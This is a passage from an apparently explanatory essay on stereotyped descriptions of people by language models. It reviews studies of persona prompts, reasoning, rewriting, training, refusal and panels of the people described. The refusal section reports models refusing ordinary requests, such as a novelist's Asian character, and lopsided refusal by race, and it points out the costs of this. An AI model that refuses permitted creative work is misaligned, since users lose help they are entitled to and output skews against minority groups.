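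The researchers chose those themes because they differed between women and men, so the list makes the descriptions look further apart than they were overall. Some of the resemblance also comes from gender labels, since "woman" and "female" were among the women's typical words. Even so, the engineers clearly still differed from one another when the prompt left out gender.

If a task does need an identity, a less direct cue may reduce stereotyping. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of asking five openly available models to speak as members of 15 groups. Some prompts named the group ("a Hispanic woman"), while others only implied it with a name ("Ms. Garcia"). Some ordered the model to take on the identity, while others presented the person's details as answers in an interview. Names and interviews led to less stereotyped self-descriptions.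 They also brought the models' answers to opinion questions closer to those of real people in the group, which suggests that the models had not simply missed the cue in the name.

Although every prompt was in English, the models still wrote up to 10.5% of their responses for Hispanic personas in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

### Instructions, reasoning and rewriting

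A user could also tell the model to avoid stereotypes. None of the studies in this section tested that instruction on descriptions of people. If overcorrection is real, the instruction could backfire. For example, a model told not to stereotype women might call every woman "independent".

The closest evidence comes from making models reason before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes, running each one 50 times. For example, a model might have to match seven career words and seven family words with Ben or Julia. If it gives Ben six of the career words and Julia five of the family words, it scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57. A score of 1 means every match fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall preference.

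| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The drop was largest for well-known stereotypes, such as those about race and guilt or gender and careers. Reasoning might therefore do less to reduce stereotyped uses of "resilient", which fewer people recognise as a stereotype.

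Step-by-step reasoning does not always reduce bias. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction from it in a study of ten models. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Grok 4.1 gave highly stereotyped answers both with and without reasoning. All of these tests used short, artificial tasks, so a model that matches words more evenly may still write reference letters that are as biased as before.

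A model has to notice the bias in a finished text before it can rewrite it. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own biased answers, it mostly missed the bias. A newer model might do better, but it would still need facts to replace the stereotype. An editor can change "Denise is resilient" to "Denise ran the night shift during a staff shortage" only if Denise did that. Without facts about her, a model can only choose a different compliment or invent an achievement. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn that replacing negative words with positive ones isn't enough.

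### Further training and refusal

*Redirected, Not Removed* recommends training models on examples of both favourable and unfavourable stereotypes, so that "pure" for Brahmins gets the same attention as "polluted" for Dalits, but it does not test this.

Sun and colleagues altered a smaller Llama 3 model's internal calculations so that it would treat "black" and "white" as races. Making race more prominent in the model's processing reduced stereotypical matches from 97.3% to 71.2%, which is still well above 50%. The test used negative words, not compliments.

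Instruction training may also have different effects in different languages. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested how well models detect stereotypes. In American English, a version of Llama without instruction training did better than the instruction-trained version (0.374 against 0.303), but the instruction-trained models did better in Dutch and Chinese.

Cheng and colleagues suggest refusal as an option, because a model may be unable to describe "an Asian woman" without stereotyping her. Of the models they tried, only ChatGPT refused, and only sometimes. Refusal reliably prevents a bad persona, but it also stops a novelist from getting help with an Asian character. If a model refuses only for minority groups, its users will end up with more stories about white people.

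Refusals can be lopsided in other ways. In Lee and Lai's tests, nearly all refusals occurred when the test involved race. Instructions that went against the stereotype drew 85% of o3-mini's refusals, while instructions that followed it drew 84% of Claude's. Lee and Lai worry that o3-mini's pattern suppresses text that challenges stereotypes. It may, but those instructions also told the model to group white people's names with unpleasant words, which is reasonable to refuse.

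### Review by the people described

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers wrote that raters should include members of the groups a model affects, and reported that their own raters were "more likely to be White and American". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that users in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback by January 2024. That is a much broader group, but a user who sees only one pleasant biography has no reason to complain about it.

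A review panel would need to read many texts side by side and be asked to look for flattering stereotypes as well as insults. Disabled readers have noticed problems in chatbot stories that a general rating form would miss, so there is good reason to expect such a panel to help. None of these studies measured whether using one improves a model's later writing. Members of a group also disagree, so a developer would still have to decide what to do when half of the panel likes a description that the other half finds patronising.

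### What should stay in the text

Much of the vocabulary associated with a group describes real life, so deleting all of it would remove true details along with most of these patterns. Some women wear a hijab, and some people write about their grandmother's cooking because they loved it. A Black engineer may be proud that she founded a network for Black engineers and want her biography to mention it.

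Bai and colleagues say that a "race-blind" model might be unable to detect stereotypes, so they wouldn't necessarily want a model with no associations at all. Uniform descriptions can also leave groups out. Van der Linden and colleagues found that models tended to give each occupation one typical kind of worker, so that nearly all housekeepers were Hispanic and many other jobs had hardly any Black workers.

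Whether group differences are a fault depends on the task. Lutz and colleagues did not want the models' self-descriptions to differ by race or gender alone, because real people have many other things to say about themselves. When the same models answered survey questions on behalf of a group, the researchers wanted differences, as long as they matched those between real people.

A company can apply the same idea to staff profiles by asking employees what they want included. Suppose 6 of its 50 Latino employees ask for their heritage to appear, but the chatbot mentions it in 30 of their profiles. The company should aim to keep it in those six profiles and remove it from the others. Deleting every mention would remove the stereotype, but it would also overrule the six employees who asked for it.
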